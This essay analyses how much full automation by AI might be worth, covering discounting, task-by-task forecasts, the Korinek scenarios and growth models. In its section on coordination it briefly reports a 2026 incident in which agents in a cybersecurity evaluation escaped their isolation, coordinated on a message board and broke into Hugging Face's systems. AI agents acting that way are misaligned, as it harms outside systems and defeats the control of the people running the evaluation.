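The World Bank's *Revisiting the Measurement of Comprehensive Wealth* covers 151 countries and puts human wealth at 60 percent of all wealth in 2020. The bank adds up the expected earnings of everyone now working, employed or self-employed, until they reach 65. It assumes that a 30-year-old man will earn at 50 what men of 50 with the same education earn today, allows for the chance of dying earlier, and discounts future earnings at 4 percent. To conform to international accounting standards, this edition leaves out the forecasts of wage growth that earlier editions included.

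These choices make the result much smaller than G/(r − g) would. For a 40-year-old who earns $10,000 a year, the remaining 25 years of pay are worth $156,000 at a 4 percent discount rate, ignoring the risk of death, or $192,000 if pay grows by 2 percent a year. But a machine that takes over the job also replaces everyone who would have held it later. The job's pay, growing by 2 percent a year forever, is worth $500,000. If everyone in the running example had 25 years left to work, the bank's method would value the $60 trillion wage bill at about $940 trillion, compared with $3,000 trillion for the endless stream at the same discount rate. The bank is right to stop at 65 because it is measuring what today's population owns, but an estimate for full automation has to include later generations of workers.

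Financial economists have estimated far higher values. *The Wealth-Consumption Ratio* (Lustig, Van Nieuwerburgh and Verdelhan, 2013) estimates what a claim to all future consumption by American households would sell for if investors priced it consistently with bonds and shares. It puts total wealth at $3.5 million per person in 2011, in 2005 dollars, of which 92 percent was human wealth. It values an average career of 35 years at $1 million.

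They estimate that total wealth averages 83 times a year's consumption, and they explain this with the same formula as above. With their discount rate of 3.51 percent and consumption growth of 2.31 percent, 1/(0.0351 − 0.0231) is about 83. Multiplying the wage bill by 83, rather than by the 33 in the running example, gives about $5,000 trillion.

The history of American wealth by Lustig and colleagues also shows how much the discount rate alone can change a valuation. By their account, the rise in real interest rates between 1979 and 1981 destroyed $318,000 of wealth per person. Over the next thirty years, wealth per person rose from $860,000 to $3.5 million, almost entirely because falling interest rates lowered the discount rate rather than because people could expect consumption to grow faster. An estimate of the value of full automation would have roughly quadrupled over the same period,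 even with no new information about AI.

These human-wealth figures measure an asset that workers already own, their ability to earn, rather than a gain. If machines did all the work and wages disappeared, workers would lose that asset. Employers and customers would save the same wages but have to pay for the machines. A capitalized wage bill is therefore closer to an upper limit on the wages workers could lose than to an estimate of what the world would gain.

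### Fast growth raises the discount rate

So far the discount rate has been an assumption. Economists usually explain it with the Ramsey rule:

r = impatience + curvature × growth

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. Curvature measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, they value an extra dollar half as much as before if curvature is 1, and a quarter as much if it is 2. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this reasoning to look for signs of AI in financial markets, as a later section discusses. In a shorter version of the argument, Chow and colleagues say the rule is, in one form or another, at the heart of every dynamic theory of the whole economy.

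The rule follows from asking what return would persuade someone to save one more dollar. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, curvature is 2 and consumption will be 2 percent higher next year. An extra dollar next year is worth about 4 percent less than one today because the saver will be richer, and another 1 percent less because it comes later. Saving the dollar therefore makes sense only if it earns at least 5 percent. This is the discount rate in the running example, so that rate matches what the rule gives for an economy growing at 2 percent.

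Full automation might make the economy grow at 10 percent. The same person then needs a return of 21 percent. If the yearly gain grows as fast as the economy, r − g rises from 3 percent to 11 percent, and $60 trillion a year is worth about $550 trillion instead of $2,000 trillion. In general,

r − g = impatience + (curvature − 1) × growth

so the effect of growth depends on whether curvature is above or below 1. The table gives the value of $60 trillion a year in trillions of dollars, with impatience at 1 percent.

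| Growth | Curvature 1 | Curvature 1.5 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 1,710 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 1,000 | 550 | 290 |

Faster growth lowers the present value of the gain, even though people in the fast-growing economy are much better off. Present value measures how much consumption people today should give up for an addition to future consumption, and the addition matters less if those who receive it will be rich anyway.

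The present value also depends heavily on impatience, the rate at which future welfare is discounted. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay on a model by the economist Charles Jones, suggests a rate of 2 to 4 percent a year. With a curvature of 2 and growth of 2 percent, the wage bill is worth $1,500 trillion at a rate of 2 percent and $1,000 trillion at 4 percent.

Raising g to allow for an AI boom while leaving r at 5 percent gives an infinite present value once g reaches 5 percent. When g equals r, every term in the sum is as large as the first, and when g exceeds r, each term is larger than the last, so the sum grows without limit. An infinite value means that at least one of the assumptions cannot hold forever, not that full automation is worth any sacrifice. A gain that grows faster than the rest of the economy would eventually exceed all output, and growth at 10 percent a year for centuries would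 run into physical limits. The Ramsey rule also gives an infinite value if curvature is low enough. With a curvature of 0.5 and impatience of 1 percent, this happens once growth reaches 2 percent.

If the boom is temporary, the present value is finite, but holding r fixed is still an error. Suppose that the gain and the economy both grow at 10 percent a year for twenty years and at 2 percent from then on. With r fixed at 5 percent, a gain that starts at $60 trillion a year has a present value of about $6,900 trillion, and extending the boom to thirty years raises this to $11,700 trillion. If r is instead 21 percent during the boom, as the Ramsey rule implies, and 5 percent afterward, the present value is $760 trillion, and extending the boom to thirty years lowers it to $630 trillion.

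Curvature also limits how much any amount of growth can add to welfare. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports Jones's calculation that 10 percent annual growth would raise incomes more than fiftyfold in 40 years. American output per person doubled in the past 40 years. Jones uses a curvature of 1, at which every doubling adds the same amount to welfare, so a fiftyfold rise is worth between five and six doublings. At a curvature of 2, the first doubling provides half of all the welfare that growth could ever add, and the rest of the fiftyfold rise provides most of the other half.

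The remaining problem with Russell's $13,500 trillion is that it values an extra $1,000 equally for everyone, though the money is worth far more to someone living on $10,000 a year than to someone living on $100,000. If we treat the world as one person with the average income and count each extra dollar as worth less than the one before, the yearly gain of $674 trillion is worth as much as $174 trillion is to people at today's incomes with a curvature of 1, and $68 trillion with a curvature of 2.

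Discounting those amounts at 5 percent would count the effect of being richer twice, because the 5 percent already includes an allowance for growth. The rate should reflect only impatience. At 1 percent, the total is $17,400 trillion or $6,800 trillion, depending on the curvature, and at 2 percent it is half as much. Russell's figure is within this range, but his method would have given the same number even if people placed no value on the last $90,000. The averaging probably makes these results too low, because Russell's scenario would raise the poorest people's incomes the most.

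The rule treats growth as more of the same consumption. The economics blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Much of the growth from AI might come as new goods. If a rich person's next dollar could buy a treatment that slows aging, that dollar might be worth nearly as much as a dollar is today. The curvature that fits ordinary consumption would then be too high, and a lower one would bring back some of the large values in the table.

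### Catastrophe and risk

A yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone raises the discount rate, just as impatience does, because a gain is worthless if nobody is alive to enjoy it. Chow and colleagues include the probability of death in their measure of impatience for this reason. In the running example, a 1 percent yearly risk raises the discount rate from 5 to 6 percent and lowers the present value from $2,000 trillion to about $1,500 trillion. If the discount rate starts at 3 percent, the same risk halves the present value from $6,000 trillion to $3,000 trillion. Jones's model also uses a 1 percent yearly risk, which amounts to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe over 40 years.

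If AI causes the risk, raising the discount rate on the gain is not enough, because people would also lose what they would have had without AI. World output of $110 trillion, growing at 2 percent a year, is worth about $3,670 trillion at a 5 percent discount rate and $2,750 trillion at 6 percent. The loss of $920 trillion offsets more than half of the $1,500 trillion gain, and it does not include the value of the lives themselves.

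Some risks are better handled by a single multiplication than by a higher discount rate. A one-time 10 percent chance of disaster when full automation arrives reduces the expected gain by 10 percent, whatever the rate. Similarly, the possibility that full automation never happens can be handled by multiplying the gain by the probability that it does. Raising r instead would reduce distant gains far more than early ones, as if the machines became less likely to exist each year after their invention.

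A risk premium raises the discount rate for gains that tend to arrive when people are already doing well. Shares have a high premium because they lose value in bad times, when their owners most need money. Lustig and colleagues estimate the premium on shares at 6.41 percent a year, but at only 2.38 percent for a claim to all consumption, which fluctuates much less. If the wage bill grows 2 percent a year, adding the lower premium to their safe rate of about 1.5 percent gives it a present value of about $3,200 trillion, while adding the higher one gives about $1,000 trillion.

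The right risk premium for the gain from full automation depends on who is valuing it. For society as a whole, automation pays off in the futures where people are richest, which is a reason to use a high premium. But for a worker who would lose their wages, a share in an AI developer is insurance because it pays most when those wages are gone, so it would be worth buying even at a low expected return.

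Even a boom need not raise the safe interest rate when people face very different prospects. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model of this kind, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, the safe rate falls to nearly zero, and the premium on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. In that economy, $60 trillion a year, growing at 11 percent, would have an infinite present value if discounted at the safe rate, but less than $670 trillion if discounted at the return on shares. The return on shares is the better rate for valuing what a developer would earn, because profits go to shareholders.

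## Adding up gains task by task

The present values in the previous section use the wage bill as a stand-in for the yearly gain. Economists who forecast the effects of AI over the next decade usually calculate this gain task by task. They estimate which tasks AI can do, how much cheaper it makes them and what share of all costs they account for, and then add up the savings.

### Hulten's theorem

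The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that this sum works for small changes. If the cost of a task falls slightly, the whole economy's productivity rises by the task's share of all costs times the percentage saved. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of all costs and software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources, so productivity rises by about 0.5 percent.

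Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to the combined amount of labor and capital. Output can rise by more than TFP, because a more productive economy attracts investment.

The calculation leaves out how firms reorganize when bookkeeping gets cheaper. This omission matters little because firms were already using the cheapest mix of inputs, so a slight change in the mix hardly affects total cost. Bookkeepers who are no longer needed also produce about as much value in their next job as they were paid in their old one. Both results require competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

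The theorem becomes unreliable for large changes because they alter the cost shares. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a common assumption in this literature, a 90 percent fall in the unit cost of bookkeeping would reduce its share of all costs from 5 percent to 1.6 percent. Another 10 percent saving would then add 0.16 percent to productivity, about a third as much as the first.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

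### Acemoglu's multiplication and three larger estimates

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) applies the theorem to the next ten years in the United States, using four numbers:

- AI can do or speed up about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages.
- Using it will be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of those.
- It saves 27 percent of the labor cost where firms use it, the average result of two experiments.
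- Labor makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned.

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, so productivity rises by 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53 percent because he argues that the experiments covered easy tasks and that later tasks will be harder. A 0.66 percent gain across the whole world in the running example would be worth about $0.7 trillion a year, or a little over 1 percent of the wage bill.

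The inputs are all fractions, so their product is small, but it grows quickly if several of them are too low and are corrected upward. The table changes the inputs one after another.

| Inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% |
| Exposed share of 40% | 1.3% |
| Exposed share of 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed share of 60%, profitable share of 80% | 6.9% |
| The same, with a saving of 50% | 12.8% |

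The profitable share seems the weakest of the four. It comes from a study that compared the cost of building computer vision systems with the wages they would save. That cost has little to do with the cost of a language model that thousands of firms can rent, and falling computing costs would raise the share anyway.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel make a similar objection in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They keep Acemoglu's formula but take the inputs from other studies, mainly raising the exposed and profitable shares. Their middle estimate is about 0.7 points of extra productivity growth a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Shares such as 60 and 80 percent, shown in the fourth row of the table, are enough to produce it. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, and the low end is close to Acemoglu's result.

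The Goldman Sachs forecast of an extra 1.5 points a year comes from Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani's *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They estimate that AI could automate about a quarter of current work. Their ten-year period starts only once adoption is widespread, which avoids most of the question of whether automation is profitable. They also count the output of displaced workers in their new jobs. Their figure is for output per worker, so it doesn't need to be scaled down by the labor share. If firms automated a quarter of all work and saved 60 percent of its cost, output per worker would rise by roughly 15 percent, or about 1.5 points a year for a decade.

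The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) that AI will raise output by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. It treats about 40 percent of the economy as exposed, twice Acemoglu's share, and assumes that savings rise from about 25 percent to 40 percent over the coming decades. The larger exposed share accounts for most of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate.

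These forecasters are all estimating the effects of partial automation. They disagree about how much of today's work AI will take over in a decade and how much that will save, and Hulten's theorem doesn't determine either.

### Three scenarios for the United States in 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a model that represents these disagreements as different values of the same inputs. It divides American workers into two groups. The cognitive group makes up 62 percent of employment and includes managers, professionals, salespeople and office workers. The other group includes everyone else, from electricians to home health aides, and in the model AI can neither do their work nor speed it up. Output combines all tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI either does a cognitive task alone, and the payment for it goes to capital, or helps a worker do it faster.

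All three scenarios start from mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks and did about a tenth of that work. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done with AI, out of all tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on those tasks | 26% | 36% | 55% |
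| Part of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Under Hulten's theorem, the gain in the substantial scenario is the 12 percent of tasks affected, multiplied by a labor share of 60 percent and by the saving. Korinek and colleagues measure the saving as a logarithm, 0.45, which suits larger changes better than a percentage. The theorem gives a gain of 0.032, compared with 0.029 from the exact solution. In the extreme scenario, the theorem gives 0.144 and the exact solution about 0.122, so the theorem's error is already noticeable when 30 percent of tasks are affected.

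| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Productivity (TFP), compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Growth of output in the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

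The productivity gain in the modest scenario is almost the same as in Acemoglu's estimate, but it comes several years sooner. Penn Wharton's projected gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 is much closer to the modest scenario than to the substantial one, although Korinek and colleagues group it with forecasts similar in size to the substantial scenario.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page to the paper, puts American output in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion in the three scenarios, at 2025 prices. Without AI it would be about $33.5 trillion, so the yearly gain ranges from about $0.5 trillion to $11 trillion.

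Output rises by much more than productivity because the economy adds capital. The model starts with about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so the 56 percent larger capital stock in the extreme scenario means about $66 trillion of extra capital, or nearly two years of American output. Most of it would have to be added between 2027 and 2030, when the scenarios diverge. Replacing what wears out, at the model's 5 percent a year, would then take $3.3 trillion of the $11 trillion gain, so consumption would rise by less than the full gain even after the buildup ended.

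Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify this by noting that investors around the world finance computing capacity and that builders can complete it in a year or two. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the output gain in the extreme scenario drops from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent below its level without AI instead of 10 percent above it.

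The labor share falls because automating a task moves its whole wage bill to capital. A firm that replaces $100 of wages with $90 of machine services saves $10, but workers lose $100. In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls by a quarter while output rises by a third, so total labor income hardly changes and nearly the entire gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. A transfer of about 9 percent of output would restore the income of cognitive workers.

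The model may understate the extreme case because AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy and, with it, the research budget. By 2030 this raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent, and better ideas do not lead to more automation in the model. The paper calls its innovation effects a likely lower bound. According to Anthropic, more than one economist who reviewed a draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

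Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed their expectations into the model. The median output gain was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks suited to it. The survey records opinion rather than evidence about AI, but it suggests the public disagrees about as widely as the economists do.

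### Why the sum fails at full automation

Suppose that machines can profitably do all tasks, that they save 90 percent of the cost, and that labor's share is 55 percent, as in the running example. Multiplying these gives a gain of 49.5 percent of output, or about $54 trillion a year. This equals the amount buyers saved on the work they were already buying when machines cost a tenth of the wage. The wage-bill method is therefore Hulten's theorem applied to all labor at once.

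The theorem can't support this use. It assumes that displaced workers produce output worth their old wage in other jobs, but full automation leaves no other jobs. It also holds cost shares fixed, even though tasks not yet automated make up a growing share of total costs as the rest get cheaper.

An exact calculation allows the shares to change. At an elasticity of 0.5, output Y is the harmonic mean of the amounts of all tasks, so 1/Y is the average of 1 divided by each amount. With one unit of every task, output is 1. In the extreme case where half the tasks become free and unlimited, their terms fall to zero, 1/Y drops to ½ and output doubles to 2. The workers who did those tasks can then move to the other half, which doubles the amount of each remaining task and doubles output again, to 4.

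In general, if a share b of tasks becomes free and s is the elasticity, output rises by the factor

(1 − b)^(−1/(1 − s))

The table shows the factor for three elasticities. The last column assumes that machines cost a tenth of the wage instead of nothing, with the total supply of resources held fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.25, free | s = 0.5, free | s = 0.75, free | s = 0.5, a tenth of the wage |
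|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| One third | 1.7 | 2.25 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 100 | 10,000 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 460 | 10,000 | 100 million | 9.6 |
| 100% | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value | 10 |

The elasticity hardly matters when 2 percent of tasks are automated, but it matters more than anything else at 90 percent. It is also hard to measure, and Korinek and colleagues cite estimates on both sides of 1. At an elasticity of 1 or more, making even 2 percent of tasks free would give infinite output.

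The columns for free machines also show that automating the last few tasks adds the most output. At an elasticity of 0.5, going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks automated multiplies output by another hundred. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that everyone can move into the remaining 1 percent of today's tasks and be as productive there as the people who do them now. But because the gains are so uneven, a forecast for the first 10 or 30 percent of tasks can't simply be scaled up.

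At 100 percent the formula divides by zero, because every task is free and nothing scarce is left to limit output. The last column stays finite because machines still use resources, so output per unit of resources can rise only as much as costs fall. But even that column is calculated with a fixed supply of resources. Fully automated factories could build more machines, and accounting for that requires a growth model.

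### Weak links

Economists call a task a weak link if a shortage of it holds back everything else, as physical work did in the first section when desk work became unlimited. Every task is a weak link when the elasticity is below 1.

Jones and Tonetti use this idea to argue that even spectacular automation can have modest effects. If AI did all the work of the software industry, about 2 percent of output, with infinite productivity, output would rise by about 2 percent. If it did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output, the gain would be 50 percent. Their figures are lower than those in the table because they assume that displaced workers and equipment stay idle. If these moved to other tasks, the second gain would be 125 percent, slightly more than the doubling in Epoch AI's most conservative scenario for remote work. With workers and equipment still idle but an elasticity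 of 0.75, Jones and Tonetti's calculation gives a gain of 238 percent.

They support the argument with American history. They separate improvements in machines from improvements in people and find that machines improved at least 6 percentage points a year faster between 1950 and 2023. This raised productivity mainly because firms kept handing more tasks to machines. If machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have had no productivity growth since then. Machines would have become extremely good at a few tasks, and capital would have received less than 1 percent of income in 2023 instead of 42 percent.

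The paper then projects this process forward, with automation speeding up research as well as production. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually exceeds 5 percent a year. Yet output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and 19 percent higher in 2060. The first 75 years look much the same whether or not machines eventually take over every task. In the long run, growth becomes explosive if they do, but if 5 percent of tasks always need a person, it eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve.

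Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are shaky. They asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did in each industry and decade, and they warn that their numbers are likely to change. If automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, freezing it in 1950 would have removed at least 45 percent of productivity growth, rather than all of it.

A larger difficulty is that weak links alone do not explain the 4 percent. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the three scenarios, and both use an elasticity of 0.5, yet the extreme scenario has output 32 percent higher by 2030. The main difference is the speed of automation. In the historical data, American businesses automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, automating 27 percent of them would take around 18 years. In the extreme scenario, AI automates that share, nearly all of it in under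 four years. Someone who expects AI to spread much faster than tractors and computers did can accept the logic of weak links and still reject the slow forecast.

Under full automation, human labor would no longer limit output, but factors such as energy, materials and the time it takes to build still would.

### Coordination between agents

All of these calculations assume that the economy's output follows from what AI can do on each task. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, dispute this in *Organizing Intelligence*. They point out that AI already matches or exceeds people in many domains, yet the economy has changed little. Their explanation is that tests measure agents one at a time, but production takes place in organizations, where output depends on how well members work together as well as on their skills.

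Their model has weak links too, but it applies them to skills within a firm. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, the harmonic mean of the two. So does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. A group of complementary people can therefore outperform AI that is better than any one of them, because copies of the same model share the same weaknesses.

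Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. In their worked example, a firm with m members and average coordination c produces, for each member,

competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off quickly. The last term is the loss from keeping everyone coordinated. When c is below 1, this loss grows with the size of the firm, and output per member is highest at 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members. If c is above 1, the last term becomes a benefit and a larger firm is always more productive.

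Working out the formula for a competence of 5 gives these results:

| Coordination | Size of firm | Output per member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, like the human specialists | 6 (best size) | 14 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 (best size) | 20 |
| 0.99 | 174 (best size) | 27 |
| 1.04 | 1 million (no best size) | 50 |
| 1.20 | 1 million (no best size) | 460 |

Better skills multiply a firm's output at any size but don't change the best size for the firm. Imas and colleagues find that even AI with superhuman skills would work in firms of about seven copies if it coordinated no better than the average person in the example. Once coordination exceeds 1, a single giant AI firm can take over any market large enough to absorb its output, while people may keep working in smaller markets.

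This is a problem for task-by-task sums, because Hulten's theorem requires constant returns to scale and a firm beyond the threshold has increasing returns. But crossing the threshold may not change much in practice. A firm with a million copies and a coordination of 1.04 produces less than twice as much per copy as a firm with 174 copies and a coordination of 0.99. The gain becomes enormous only well beyond the threshold, and nobody knows whether AI will get that far. The formula is also an illustration, and Imas and colleagues call it a little ad hoc.

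The model can also produce sudden changes that a sum over tasks would miss. In one variant, AI's skills stay fixed while its coordination improves steadily from 0.80. Near 0.85, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than human firms, and the number of specialists employed drops from twelve to zero at once. In another variant, where people and AI work in the same firm and AI's skills improve instead, the number of specialists declines gradually.

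The evidence so far suggests that AI is weak at coordination. Imas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in which adding agents made sequential planning 39 to 70 percent worse. More recently, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Imas and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident as a failure of organizational control. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation set up a message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not doing their assigned work, but the incident is also evidence that large groups of them can act together.

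The companion essay, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), argues that tests of single agents miss this ability. In a note announcing the work, Imas recommends tracking the ability more closely and expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. Wages also change first in the worked example. When AI only matches the average person in skill and coordination, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall by 30 percent.

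## Growth models in which machines can do all work

The sum over tasks held the supply of resources fixed. Growth models drop that assumption and calculate, year by year, what happens when fully automated factories use part of their output to build more machines. Growth speeds up in most of these models, but the estimates range from about 5 percent a year to a doubling of output every year.

### Labor that can be built

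In the Bank of England keynote *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) divides economic history by which inputs to production people could produce more of. In farming societies, the population grew whenever there was enough food, and land was the bottleneck. Industrial economies can produce more capital but not more workers, and after full automation they could produce more of both.

The Cobb-Douglas function from the first section shows what difference this makes. With machine labor M added to human labor L, it becomes

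Y = A K^a (L + M)^(1−a)

where a is capital's share of income, 45 percent in the running example.

Today M is zero. If capital doubles and the workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.45, or 37 percent. But wear and tear also doubles, so replacing worn-out capital takes up a growing share of saving. Eventually it takes up all saving, and growth stops unless technology improves or the population grows.

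Now suppose that a machine worker costs q dollars to build. A dollar spent on ordinary capital adds aY/K to yearly output, and a dollar spent on machine workers adds (1 − a)Y/(q(L + M)). Firms buy whichever adds more until the two amounts are equal. Once machine workers vastly outnumber people, firms therefore hold 45 percent of their wealth as ordinary capital and 55 percent as machine workers. With W for total wealth, K is aW and M is (1 − a)W/q. Substituting these into the production function gives

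Y = BW, where B = A a^a (1 − a)^(1−a) / q^(1−a)

Doubling wealth now doubles output, so returns no longer diminish. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of wealth wears out each year, wealth and output both grow at the rate sB − d.

Suppose each worker today uses $90,000 of capital and produces $30,000 a year, and 5 percent of all capital and machines wears out each year. The table shows long-run growth if technology does not improve.

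| Cost of a machine worker | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | None in the long run | 3% |
| $30,000 | 3% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 9% | 23% |
| $3,000 | 22% | 49% |

The $90,000 machine meets the definition of full automation because, with interest and wear at 5 percent each, it costs $9,000 a year, well below the wage of $16,500. Yet if people save a quarter of their income, output levels off at about three times its present amount. So full automation doesn't by itself guarantee lasting growth. Machine workers must also be cheap relative to what they produce, or people must save much more. The table leaves out electricity and other running costs. If all capital and machines wore out at 10 percent a year instead of 5, growth would be five percentage points lower, which would end long-run growth in the two cases where the table shows 3 percent.

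Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed this literature, conclude that fully automating production would "dramatically raise the growth rate", a result they call robust. The table suggests it is robust as long as machine labor is fairly cheap.

### Ten times the labor, or twice as much every year

Until capital grows in proportion, the effect of extra labor on output depends on the labor share. With capital fixed, ten times the labor multiplies output by 3.2 if the labor share is 0.5, by 4.0 if it is 0.6 and by 4.6 if it is two thirds. Once capital has also increased tenfold, output is ten times as large whatever the labor share.

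Catching up takes a long time at ordinary rates of saving. If the economy has three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, a tenfold increase in capital requires adding 27 years' worth of today's output. At the running example's labor share of 55 percent, that increase would take about 27 years if people saved a quarter of output, and about ten years if they saved half.

Cunningham's 2026 draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* considers a labor force that keeps growing. He starts with 100 million AI systems that can each do one person's work, roughly the number of H100-equivalent chips he expects to exist in 2030. He assumes that they are all in the United States and that their number doubles every year, so the effective labor force roughly doubles too. With a labor share of two thirds, his formula multiplies GDP by 2^(2/3) each year, a rise of 59 percent even before capital grows,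 though he writes that the rise would be a third. If people save a quarter of output, growth increases from about 60 percent in the first year to 75 percent in the fifth and 95 percent in the tenth.

Those figures assume that the whole labor force doubles from the start. The American labor force has about 170 million people, so doubling the number of machines from 100 million to 200 million raises total labor by only 37 percent and output by 24 percent. In the second year output rises by 34 percent, which happens to match Cunningham's figure. The workforce comes close to doubling only when machines greatly outnumber people.

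Cunningham also takes the yearly doubling as given, based on trends in chip production. But at $30,000 per machine worker, the first doubling would cost $3 trillion, about a tenth of American output.

### A planner free to invest

In these examples the saving rate is an assumption. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper by Epoch AI, presents a model that works out how much it would be best to invest. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and it has three modules:

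- The AI development module converts spending on chips, factories, data centers and research into effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
- The automation module converts effective compute into work. More compute for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more compute for running it increases the number of "digital workers" doing them.
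- The macroeconomic module combines digital and human workers with capital and natural resources to produce output, part of which goes back into AI.

An imaginary planner chooses all saving and investment to maximize the present value of consumption. Building too fast raises costs, so the planner cannot add unlimited computing power at once.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30 percent a year, requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These results allow for weak links, since GATE's elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6.

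Part of the early boom may be a level effect. By the formula in the previous section, making 30 percent of tasks free at an elasticity of 0.6 would multiply labor services by about 2.5. If that happened over five years, labor services would grow about 20 percent a year, but this growth would not continue unless AI automated more tasks.

By default, the model has the economy growing at 23 percent a year in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, so they tested three additions that slow growth. The first assumes that developers capture only part of the value of their research and so do less of it. The second makes investors unsure how far automation can go, with even odds that it stops at 30 percent of tasks or can reach all of them. The third assumes that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks,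 and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

The model's best-known result is that the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with commitments of $500 billion for projects such as OpenAI's Stargate data centers. They attribute the high figure to how much there is to gain, since they estimate that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. The stakes are similar in the running example, where the gain has a present value of $2,000 trillion and a one-year delay reduces it by about $57 trillion. Spending an extra $25 trillion would therefore be worthwhile if it brought full automation forward by a little over five months.

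This figure changes less than one might expect when the model includes factors that slow growth. Assuming that developers ignore part of the value of their research barely changes it. Adding investors' uncertainty lowers it from 24 percent of world output to around 15 percent, still far more than anyone invests.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, though they admit they cannot explain most of it. The model's assumptions may explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) calls a similar figure, nearly $20 trillion a year, unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. The model also assumes that any task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation, and a planner who knows this for certain will spend far more than investors who are unsure.

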